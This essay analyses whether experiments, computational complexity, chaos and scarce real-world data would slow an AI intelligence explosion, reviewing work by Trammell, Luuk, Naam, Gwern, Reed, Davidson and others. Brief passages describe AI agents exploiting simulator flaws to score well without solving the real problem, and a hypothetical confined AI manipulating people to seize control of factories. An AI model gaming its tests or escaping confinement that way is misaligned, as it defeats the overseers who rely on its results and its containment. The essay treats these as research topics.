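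How fast ability appears to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Switching between a measure and its logarithm can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, because when a measure goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

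### Amdahl's law

For a single project, the effect of waiting is easy to calculate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If thinking makes up a fraction $f$ of a project and becomes $S$ times faster, then:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/S}$$

With infinitely fast thinking, the speed-up is $1/(1-f)$. This is tenfold if waiting takes 10% of the project, but only twofold if waiting takes half. In the example above, the test took a quarter of the first round, so later rounds could be at most four times as fast. Thinking doesn't have to be infinitely fast to get most of the speed-up. When waiting takes 10%, thinking 100 times faster already gives a 9.2-fold speed-up, close to the tenfold limit.

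In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to scientific progress but calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes the bottlenecks stay in the same proportions. The law is exact for a fixed list of steps but much less reliable as a forecast, because researchers who could do much more thinking would choose different steps.

The slow steps may also get faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives rough upper limits of a 100-fold speed-up for thinking tasks and a 25-fold speed-up for physical tasks done with the help of robots. At those limits, a project that divides its time equally between the two could run 40 times faster. If only the thinking tasks sped up, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to less than twofold.

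Extra work on some tasks may partly make up for a shortage of work on others. Tadepalli derives a limit on how much research capacity can rise when AI has unlimited computing power but people still have to do some of the tasks. If people do 10% of the tasks, and the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, the limit is tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which still makes the tasks complements, the limit is a hundredfold. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

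### Ways to wait less

Better thinkers may need fewer tests because they learn more from each one, even if the tests are no faster. Suppose one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, and a test can show whether a batch of parts contains the faulty one. Testing the parts one by one takes about 512 tests on average. An engineer who tests half of the remaining parts each time needs only ten, and with carefully overlapping batches, all ten tests can run at once.

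*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical experiments are unlikely to prevent a huge acceleration in technology. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labor to designing the most useful ones and analyzing the results. Simulation can help with the design. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes systems that would work out what each rival hypothesis predicts, then run the experiment most likely to distinguish between those hypotheses.

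This fails when the true explanation is not on the list, or when no available test can separate the candidates. Even a test designed by someone very intelligent also needs enough observations. If a fault occurs at random about once in 10,000 hours of operation, someone has to run machines for a total of about 30,000 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Thirty thousand machines could complete those hours in one hour. Parallel testing saves a lot of time when the tests are independent and there is enough equipment, but it would not reveal a fault that appears only after ten years of wear. Engineers can speed up wear with heat or vibration, though they need some slow tests to check whether accelerated wear resembles normal wear.

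Parallel testing also fails when researchers cannot design the second test until they know the result of the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Standard growth models don't include this limit, so progress in them can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

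Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or an accurate simulator of the factory, raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. To find out, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time.

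The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how a model relates research effort to the pace of progress. A common assumption is that the pace rises with the three-quarters power of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 180,000 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In a footnote that credits the point to Trammell, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a logarithm instead, to represent tasks that researchers have to do in sequence. With the same starting conditions, the speed-up is only about 13-fold. The paper acknowledges that the case for a tenfold acceleration of technology is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

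Simulation can replace some tests. It works best when scientists know the underlying laws well and can calculate their consequences with little computing power. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a good way to discard weak ideas, but not as a like-for-like replacement for experiments. Many simulators only roughly approximate physical processes, and AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws that let them score well without solving the real problem. A more capable agent might therefore need a more accurate simulator, since it would search harder and find more of the simulator's errors.

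Simulators also need real-world data to show where their results can be trusted, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out. A simulator that works well for familiar designs may fail on the unfamiliar ones that would be most valuable. Scientists have probably overlooked a great deal in existing results, and an AI could find some of it without waiting for new data. But Tomašev and colleagues note that records of past conditions mostly show correlations. Without further assumptions, these records cannot reliably show what would happen if someone did something new.

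### How much better guesses are worth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) treat the search for hypotheses as prediction over a vast space of combinations, with AI able to replace theory or intuition in suggesting where to look. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates the value of better predictions if every idea still has to be tested.

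In the simulation, a searcher faces 100 hypotheses, some of which it already knows to be true. Whether an untested hypothesis raises its score depends on what else it has found, and some hypotheses become testable only after earlier discoveries. Most settings also include duds, which never help. The searcher tests one hypothesis at a time, and each test takes a fixed amount of time. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random.

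If $s$ is this probability and $q$ is the share of available hypotheses that would help, the chance of a useful pick is $s + (1-s)q$. The advantage of a more intelligent searcher over an ordinary one is therefore:

$$\frac{s_{\text{high}} + (1-s_{\text{high}})q}{s_{\text{low}} + (1-s_{\text{low}})q}$$

For a searcher with $s$ at 0.9 and an ordinary one with $s$ at 0.1, the advantage is only 1.7-fold if half of the hypotheses would help. It rises to 8.3-fold if one in a hundred would help, and can never exceed ninefold. Luuk ran each setting 100 times and measured how long the searchers took to make all the progress they could. The unit of time in the results is the length of one quick test:

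| Setting | Ordinary ($s$ = 0.1) | Highly intelligent ($s$ = 0.9) | Perfect ($s$ = 1) | Advantage of highly intelligent over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8-fold |
| 70% known at the start, three duds per real hypothesis | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5-fold |
| 10% known at the start, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6-fold |
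| As above, but tests take 100 times as long and findings interact more | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9-fold |

Adding duds barely slowed the highly intelligent searcher, and its advantage grew mainly because the ordinary searcher wasted so much time on them. The highly intelligent searcher had its largest advantage when tests were slow, but it still took about 93 times as long as with quick tests. A system can therefore have a large advantage over people and still progress slowly. When Luuk made ten of the quick tests take twenty times as long, the advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, much as Amdahl's law would suggest, because the highly intelligent searcher had little other wasted time to cut.

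Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through physical invention. Intelligence is most valuable in large spaces full of bad ideas, where it is also hardest to predict what will work. A searcher that always picked the best hypothesis would already know most of what the tests were supposed to reveal. The simulation leaves out this difficulty because it gives a searcher the same $s$ in every setting. If $s$ falls as the space grows and findings interact more, the last two rows overstate what intelligence can do.

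The ninefold ceiling follows from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1, so it is not a measurement. If ordinary researchers picked the best available test only 1% of the time, the ceiling would be 90-fold. The more useful result is the time taken by the perfect searcher, which still has to test its discoveries one after another.

Even that is a minimum only under the simulation's rules, where each test gives a yes or no about a single hypothesis. This rules out batch tests, which can find one faulty part among 1,024 in ten tries. Luuk replies that a new testing method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers have to check against reality before they can rely on it. That is a good reason to expect the first use of a new method to be slow, but a much weaker reason to expect the hundredth use to be slow. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation does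 not capture.

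## Does the complexity of real problems limit what greater intelligence can do?

Even if every test gave an instant result, some problems might be too hard for extra intelligence to make much difference. Critics of a fast takeoff have argued this using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and chaos theory, which studies systems in which tiny errors grow into large ones.

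### When each added element doubles the cost

Suppose a company wants the best combination of projects to fund, and its computer can check every combination of 50 projects in a day. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, because every old combination can be kept as it is or have the new project added. A computer a thousand times as powerful could check only about 60 projects in a day, since ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

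Extra compute goes much further on problems that get harder more slowly. In each row below, the original computer could handle a problem of size 50:

| How cost grows with size $n$ | Size handled with 1,000 times the compute | Size handled with 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | about 1,600 | 50,000 |
| $n^3$ | 500 | 5,000 |
| $2^n$ | 60 | 70 |

A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that efficiently, whether or not it can find one. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, which means an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all of NP. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) lists famous examples,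 including the traveling salesman problem (finding a short route through many cities) and satisfiability (finding a way to meet a long list of logical conditions at once). Nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

The novelist Ramez Naam used this to argue against fast takeoff in two guest posts on the writer Charlie Stross's blog. He noted that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet modeling molecules is still hard. He made the point more generally in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, saying that exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress on NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP). Hertling (2014) replied in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*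 that the answer depends on a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, has revived the argument in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* (2026). He argues that hard problems are common enough in nature to limit any AI, much as they limit people. His main example is cryptography, which protects messages by forcing an attacker to solve a problem that no known method can solve in a reasonable time.

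### The difficulty spreadsheet

Naam also applied the argument to AI that designs AI. In his first post he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But that calculation works only if a team can build an AI no more intelligent than itself, and the team in his example built one twice as intelligent.

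Naam's second post used a more careful model, a spreadsheet by a reader named Paul Baumbart. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes Naam's account of it. In the model, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and an AI of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to build as one of intelligence 1. Naam reported that almost any non-linear difficulty prevented runaway growth, because each gain was smaller than the last and intelligence leveled off.

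The result is easy to reproduce if each AI can overcome difficulty in proportion to its own intelligence, $I$. When difficulty grows as $I^p$, each AI builds a successor of intelligence

$$I_{\text{next}} = 2\,I^{1/p}$$

With $p$ at 2, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching a ceiling of 4. With $p$ at 1.5 the ceiling is 8, and with $p$ at 1.1 it is 2,048. Difficulty is non-linear in all three cases and none leads to runaway growth, but that would be little reassurance if an AI ended up 2,048 times as capable as the first.

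Even these ceilings depend on the odd assumption that each AI gets one project of fixed size and has to start from scratch. Gwern points out that an AI could match its own intelligence just by copying itself, and that it could also use more computing power. Suppose instead that research accumulates. If reaching intelligence $I$ takes a total of $I^2$ units of research, and an AI of intelligence $I$ does $I$ units a year, then intelligence rises by half a unit every year, without accelerating or leveling off.

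If we treat Baumbart's intelligence as the quality of AI software, this is the growth model from earlier in different notation, with $p$ equal to $1/r$. Square difficulty corresponds to an $r$ of 0.5, and linear difficulty to an $r$ of 1. The spreadsheet shows what happens if $r$ is below 1, but it isn't evidence that $r$ is below 1, and published estimates fall both above and below 1. We can't get $r$ from complexity theory either, because it classifies precisely stated problems, and nobody has stated "build a smarter mind" precisely.

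### How far hardness results reach

Gwern breaks the complexity argument into steps: most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals; solving larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards; and those rewards have only small long-term effects. Gwern thinks every step is questionable or false, and the objection to the claim that most tasks are hard is particularly strong.

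Results such as NP-hardness concern methods that have to work on every possible case, including the worst. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that if P and NP differ, even a superintelligence would have no efficient method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, but it could still solve a particular case by exploiting some regularity in it. A travelling salesman problem with 70 cities has more possible routes than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet Gwern cites an exact solution for one with 85,900 cities. Programs that solve satisfiability problems have found plans that meet more than 141 million conditions.

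This reply fails when the typical case is also hard. Cryptographers look for such problems and choose secret keys at random so that an attacker has no pattern to exploit. Adams's main example is therefore a problem people selected for its difficulty, which makes it a poor guide to how hard problems in medicine or engineering usually are.

Even in cryptography, the difficulty of the underlying problems is mostly assumed rather than proven. Zhang (2026) notes in *What AI Cannot Solve* that Anthropic used AI to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't compromise any deployed system, but they illustrate Zhang's concern that AI could discover new algorithms as well as run old ones faster. In the project example, if a new method needed only 10% more compute for each added project, instead of twice as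 much, it could handle about 360 projects with the compute that used to handle 50. The compute required would still grow exponentially, but the new method would help far more than a millionfold increase in compute would help the old one. This is a serious problem for any argument that treats greater intelligence as just more computing power.

Gwern next argues that people rarely need exact answers. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that hard problems are out of reach, but it also means that a superintelligence could shorten that route by less than 0.05%. Gwern responds that small advantages can matter a great deal in competitive settings, which is a claim about the consequences of an advantage rather than the difficulty of the problem. Approximation also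 fails entirely on some tasks, such as guessing a password, where an answer with one wrong character is useless.

People can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot doesn't need human-level vision if someone puts barcodes on the floor, and a spy agency doesn't have to break a cipher if it can steal the key. This often works, and a more intelligent system would probably find more of these shortcuts. But many of them involve changing the physical world. A company has to mark the floors of its warehouses before its robots can use them, so a shortcut that avoids a long calculation may still take a long time to build.

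Gwern's argument from constant factors and extra resources is weaker. Complexity classes ignore how fast a machine runs, so an AI could face the same kind of scaling as a person and still be a million times faster. That speed is an enormous advantage on problems in the upper rows of the table, but it would let our company with 50 projects handle only 20 more. Better code or more chips can't change how the problem scales unless someone finds a better method.

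Finally, Gwern argues that nothing in complexity theory puts people near a limit. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that hard problems might constrain brains as much as computers, and that machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours. In Go, for example, working out who wins from a given position on a board of arbitrary size is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet AI plays far better than any person. Gwern also compares animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and people have 113 times as many as a cat. People aren't anything like 113 times as good as cats at most things cats do, yet they have remade the planet. Steeply diminishing returns to brain size therefore didn't stop people from having huge effects. But the comparison doesn't show how much higher ability can go, and some of what people achieved came from knowledge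 they accumulated over generations.

### When small errors ruin a forecast

Computing power can't help if the necessary information is missing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proofs, code and chess, but helps much less in open-ended settings, where reliable information for making predictions is limited. In chaotic systems, we can calculate how quickly the useful information runs out.

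Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make the case that chaos limits AI. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $e$ doubles every $T$ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast lasts for

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

If $T$ is one day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days. The arithmetic is the same as for the projects, except that the scarce input is accuracy. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. They also argue that no intelligence could remove the error completely, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

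AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives a more extreme example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is about 244 million times as large, so an initial error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk.

These calculations rule out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories. To plan this, the AI would have to predict many chaotic steps, including what particular people will do. Parts of the brain can be chaotic too, and even a perfect copy of a brain might stop matching the original's activity within about a second. But people's habits are often predictable without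 a model of every neuron, so chaos is a much weaker objection to stories in which the AI relies on ordinary persuasion.

The limits that scientists calculate may also be wrong. Many meteorologists think that detailed weather forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, however good the measurements, because errors in small-scale motions grow fast and spread to larger ones. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's output matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in such data, but they reduced the model's error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of more precise runs, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

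Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right adjustments, so these were not real forecasts. The adjusted starting conditions helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its four-day error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the results about as much. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from canceling out GraphCast's own flaws. The experiments make the two-week limit less certain, but they don't show how anyone could make a real forecast beyond it.

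*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short online reply, objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because people make successful plans in the same chaotic world. It argues that anyone claiming chaos limits AI needs evidence that people have already found nearly all of the world's predictable patterns. This is a fair demand, but nobody has provided such evidence. Planners also often need only the statistics, as when an insurer sets prices without knowing which houses a storm will hit. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

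Control can also replace prediction. Rapidly vibrating the base of a double pendulum can hold it upright, even though it swings chaotically when left alone. AI Impacts says people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. This replaces one impossible forecast with many short, feasible ones. However, an AI would have to keep observing and acting in real time, so it couldn't work out the whole plan in advance.

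Chaos might still reduce the value of intelligence in long-term work. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, and that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a much more intelligent system. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. In discussing this argument, AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in jobs with long-term goals but doubts that people could keep up. The data could also mean that leaders need charm as well as intelligence, and that few people have a great deal of both.

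### A ceiling, a slowdown and where people stand

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* takes these arguments too far. It notes that bacteria in a dish eventually stop multiplying and that the world is hard to predict, then concludes that AI will probably stop improving near the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people know. This conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence: that intelligence has a ceiling, that progress slows as AI approaches it, and that people are already near it.

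Intelligence almost certainly has a ceiling, but several readers of the essay replied that growth could level off far above human ability. One noted that human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and by the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal, neither of which constrains a computer. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips and of neural networks. An intelligence explosion could therefore reach the limits of one technology and stop well short of the highest possible intelligence.

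Whether people are near the ceiling depends on the task. AI Impacts contrasts tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, with chess, where machines are far better, and with pinball, where nobody can plan many bounces ahead. In a field like pinball, no AI would predict far better than the best people, however long takeoff lasted. If there are many such fields, superintelligence in the usual sense may be impossible, though AI could still become superhuman in all other fields very quickly. Nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. Naam doesn't claim that people are near a general ceiling, and he said in the debate with Dvorsky that he was completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle.

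A slowdown matters most for the speed of takeoff, but its effect depends on how fast the inputs grow. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* roughly estimates that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points. The essay gives a range of 25 to 100, and cites tests in which AI gained only 15 to 20 points a year, which it treats as a lower bound. At 50 points each, it would take 18 tenfold increases to go from an IQ of 100 to 1,000. The essay's guess is that better processors might supply five before reaching a physical limit on energy use, and better algorithms perhaps another five. Those ten increases would still raise the score from 100 to 600.

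A score of 600 has no clear meaning, because nobody can calibrate an IQ test so far beyond the human range. The rule is more useful as an illustration of steeply diminishing returns. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, as the essay estimates it recently has, ability rises by 50 points a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 100,000-fold increase within a year would add 250 points, even though each point would require more compute than the last.

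## Must AI practise on real-world tasks to become good at them?

An AI system can have enormous computing power and still lack information about how a particular hospital hands over its patients at night, because nobody wrote it down. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks gaps like this limit the speed of AI development, an idea he and Cotra debated in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. A system that books travel or drives a car keeps encountering rare cases that its developers didn't foresee. Narayanan thinks systems can learn to handle these cases without programmers always having to write a rule for each one, but he expects much of that learning to happen on real tasks inside real organizations. Developers then have to wait for the rare cases to occur, and they need customers who will tolerate the mistakes.

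Costly mistakes are a problem even where data is plentiful. Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web. He thinks this is because a shopping agent takes real actions that are expensive to get wrong.

### A speed limit set by the outside world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, adopting those products and reorganizing society around them are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan adds that learning from the internet is no longer enough for AI, which now "needs to learn by doing".

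Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes the essay's main example. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any person within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. The essay also points to knowledge that companies keep secret or never write down, and to experiments on people and organizations that societies won't let AI developers run as often as they want. One of its warnings is about a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

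A reader of the commentary replied that teenagers need only tens of hours of practice to learn to drive. If people can learn that fast, the two decades are better evidence of the software's poor sample efficiency than of the difficulty of driving. This is a good reply, but a sixteen-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours in the physical world, so driving lessons build on a lot of real-world experience, even if hardly any of it was driving.

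Proving that a driver is safe also takes longer than learning to drive. If people have one fatal crash in about 100 million miles, a new kind of driver would have to go about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A teenager gets a license after a short test because we have long experience of how teenagers drive. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 300 million miles in ten months if each drove 100 miles a day, but regulators would want some of the evidence before they allowed so many cars on the road, which would delay the use of AI drivers more than it would slow their learning.

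Narayanan also said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his thesis, as would truly convincing simulations. He would be most persuaded by an experiment that developed, mostly or entirely in a lab, a real-world ability such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would accept an agent that was too slow and expensive to sell, as long as it was reliable, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

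Cotra thinks AI companies are trying to reduce the real-world practice AI needs by training it on other tasks first. She suggests that 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to train a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She suspects that agents are unreliable because they are still poor at noticing their own errors and learning from little data. If they reached human level at both, they might become reliable without long practice in every occupation. Her numbers are only illustrative, and how much the need for real-world practice slows takeoff depends on the actual size of the reduction.

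More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect the pace of human and organizational change to hold back the transformation of society. That pace could limit AI's effects even if AI needed no practice to become capable.

### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automated AI researchers largely cut off from the economy would not quickly produce superintelligence, however good they became at AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its test scores while its real abilities fall behind.

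He starts from the premise that AI gets good at what it practises. AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which would be strange if all its skills came from one general ability. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. An engineer there typically spends a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. This is decent evidence that today's models generalize poorly, but it isn't evidence about whether better learning algorithms would also need a week of work for each skill.

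For most tasks, Reed continues, AI has nothing to practise on. Programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of the steps people took. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, replacing its programming data would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are in that position now.

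Reed then argues that better sample efficiency can't help, because a system that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing from zero examples. The arithmetic is right, but the first day on the job supplies some examples. A system that needs millions of examples would gain very little from that day, while one that learned as fast as a good new employee would gain as much as the employee does. So Reed has a strong case that AI needs contact with real work, but how much it needs depends on its sample efficiency.

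Simulation is the obvious substitute for real-world practice, and Reed doubts that anyone could check it. He says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. An AI that wanted its successor to be better at winning elections could only look at the results of some test of that skill, without knowing whether the test was any good. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a report on this dispute by the AI news site Transformer, describes the problem as a catch-22, because models don't understand messy settings well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those settings.

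The SWE-bench example also shows how people can catch a bad test. If maintainers review 100 accepted solutions, they can estimate the share of bad ones to within about ten percentage points. This takes little effort for software, but a comparable check on a test of running restaurants would require opening 100 restaurants and waiting to see which survived.

Reed expects superintelligence to come through a long, expensive process of putting AI to work and learning from the results. He makes an exception for programming and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where AI companies are their own customers. He also accepts that a company could build its own factories and film the workers, but thinks this would take a lot of time and money too.

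### Davidson's reply

Davidson answers this kind of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that AI will need real-world data to learn real-world jobs, but he expects a software intelligence explosion to come first and produce learning algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people. AI would then need only about as much data as a person learns from, and the data could be just as messy.

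His argument depends on the difference between a trained model and a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. A physicist can't practise medicine without training, but the same brain could have learned either profession. Evolution shaped that brain for life on the savanna, yet it can learn string theory. On this view, the poor transfer that Reed describes is a property of trained models, and is only weak evidence about how widely a learning algorithm would work.

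Unlike evolution, developers can also measure how well a learning algorithm transfers to new tasks and act on the result. Davidson suggests that they develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real-world tasks, and repeat until it transfers well. An algorithm developed on math and programming might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a convoluted government computer system. If it learned all three, he would count that as strong evidence that it could also transfer to real-world work.

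The starting point is a long way from human sample efficiency. By his estimate, today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. He sees four ways to close the gap:

- better methods for training a model from scratch
- models that learn on the job by building up internal notes that need not be in words
- artificial training data derived from a small amount of real data
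- a search for entirely new approaches

He admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and he isn't sure that better training from scratch would be enough. He expects some combination of the four to work, partly because human brains prove that human-level sample efficiency is possible.

Two of his three examples show only that an algorithm developed in one field can work in another if data is abundant. AlphaZero learned each game by playing millions of games against itself, using a perfect copy of the rules. The transformer spread to images and audio, where training data was plentiful. But the speed-limit thesis is about fields where data is scarce, and only the human example shows a learner carrying high sample efficiency over to new kinds of work.

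The human example is good evidence that a general learning algorithm can exist, but much weaker evidence that researchers would find one quickly by working on other problems. Nobody could ask the question unless some species had evolved a general learning ability, so we can't infer from our existence how often an environment like the savanna produces one. Modern jobs are also a selected sample, since work that people couldn't learn would never have become a job. An AI would have to learn the same jobs even though nobody designed them around its strengths.

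### Can researchers choose a learning algorithm without the real problems?

Reed anticipates the reply that AI could learn on the job. He asks how researchers in a data center would know which algorithm for this was better without a realistic set of problems to test them on. Experiments that use AI to discover learning algorithms partly answer his question.

People normally write the rule by which a reinforcement learning system learns. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a project in which a computer found one. A neural network uses a learner's actions, rewards and predictions to set targets for the learner to move towards. The Google DeepMind team trained this network on 57 Atari games, adjusting it so that its learners would score higher. They then tested the finished rule on games that weren't used in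 its training, with new learners that started from nothing. The rule worked well, and a version discovered on a wider set of 103 games and simulated environments was stronger still.

This supports Davidson, because a learning rule found on one set of problems did well on others. It also partly supports Reed, because a more varied set of problems produced a better rule. All the tests were in games or simulations, so they don't show whether the rule would do well on real-world work.

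In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried something closer to Reed's isolated data center by training a teacher on sixteen artificial games defined by randomly generated neural networks. Before the teacher was trained, learners that followed it scored about the same as random play on these games. Afterwards, they closed about 90% or more of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. They did almost as well on four generated games that the teacher hadn't trained on.

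New learners then used the rule to learn six games designed by people. They scored higher than learners using the untrained rule on all six, but lower than DQN. In LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, the average score was −185 with the untrained rule, 47 with the trained rule and 188 with DQN. Gaspard thinks transfer depends on whether the training games pose the same learning problems as the target games. The artificial games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps. In Acrobot, by contrast, a learner has to swing a jointed arm to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. Learners almost always failed at this after 500,000 training steps, but four out of five had succeeded by four million.

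The experiment used less than 1% of the practice that went into DiscoRL's 57-game rule, so too little training may partly explain the weak results. It was also run only once. Still, the experiment shows that a learning rule can improve at real games without having seen any, and that the improvement can be far too small to be useful.

Human-designed algorithms have a similar record. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, moving one from video games to robots has taken substantial effort, expertise and computing power, because researchers have to readjust its settings. The same paper presents Dreamer, an algorithm meant to master new kinds of task without readjustment. The need for readjustment may therefore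 be temporary, and automated researchers could do a lot of it in the meantime.

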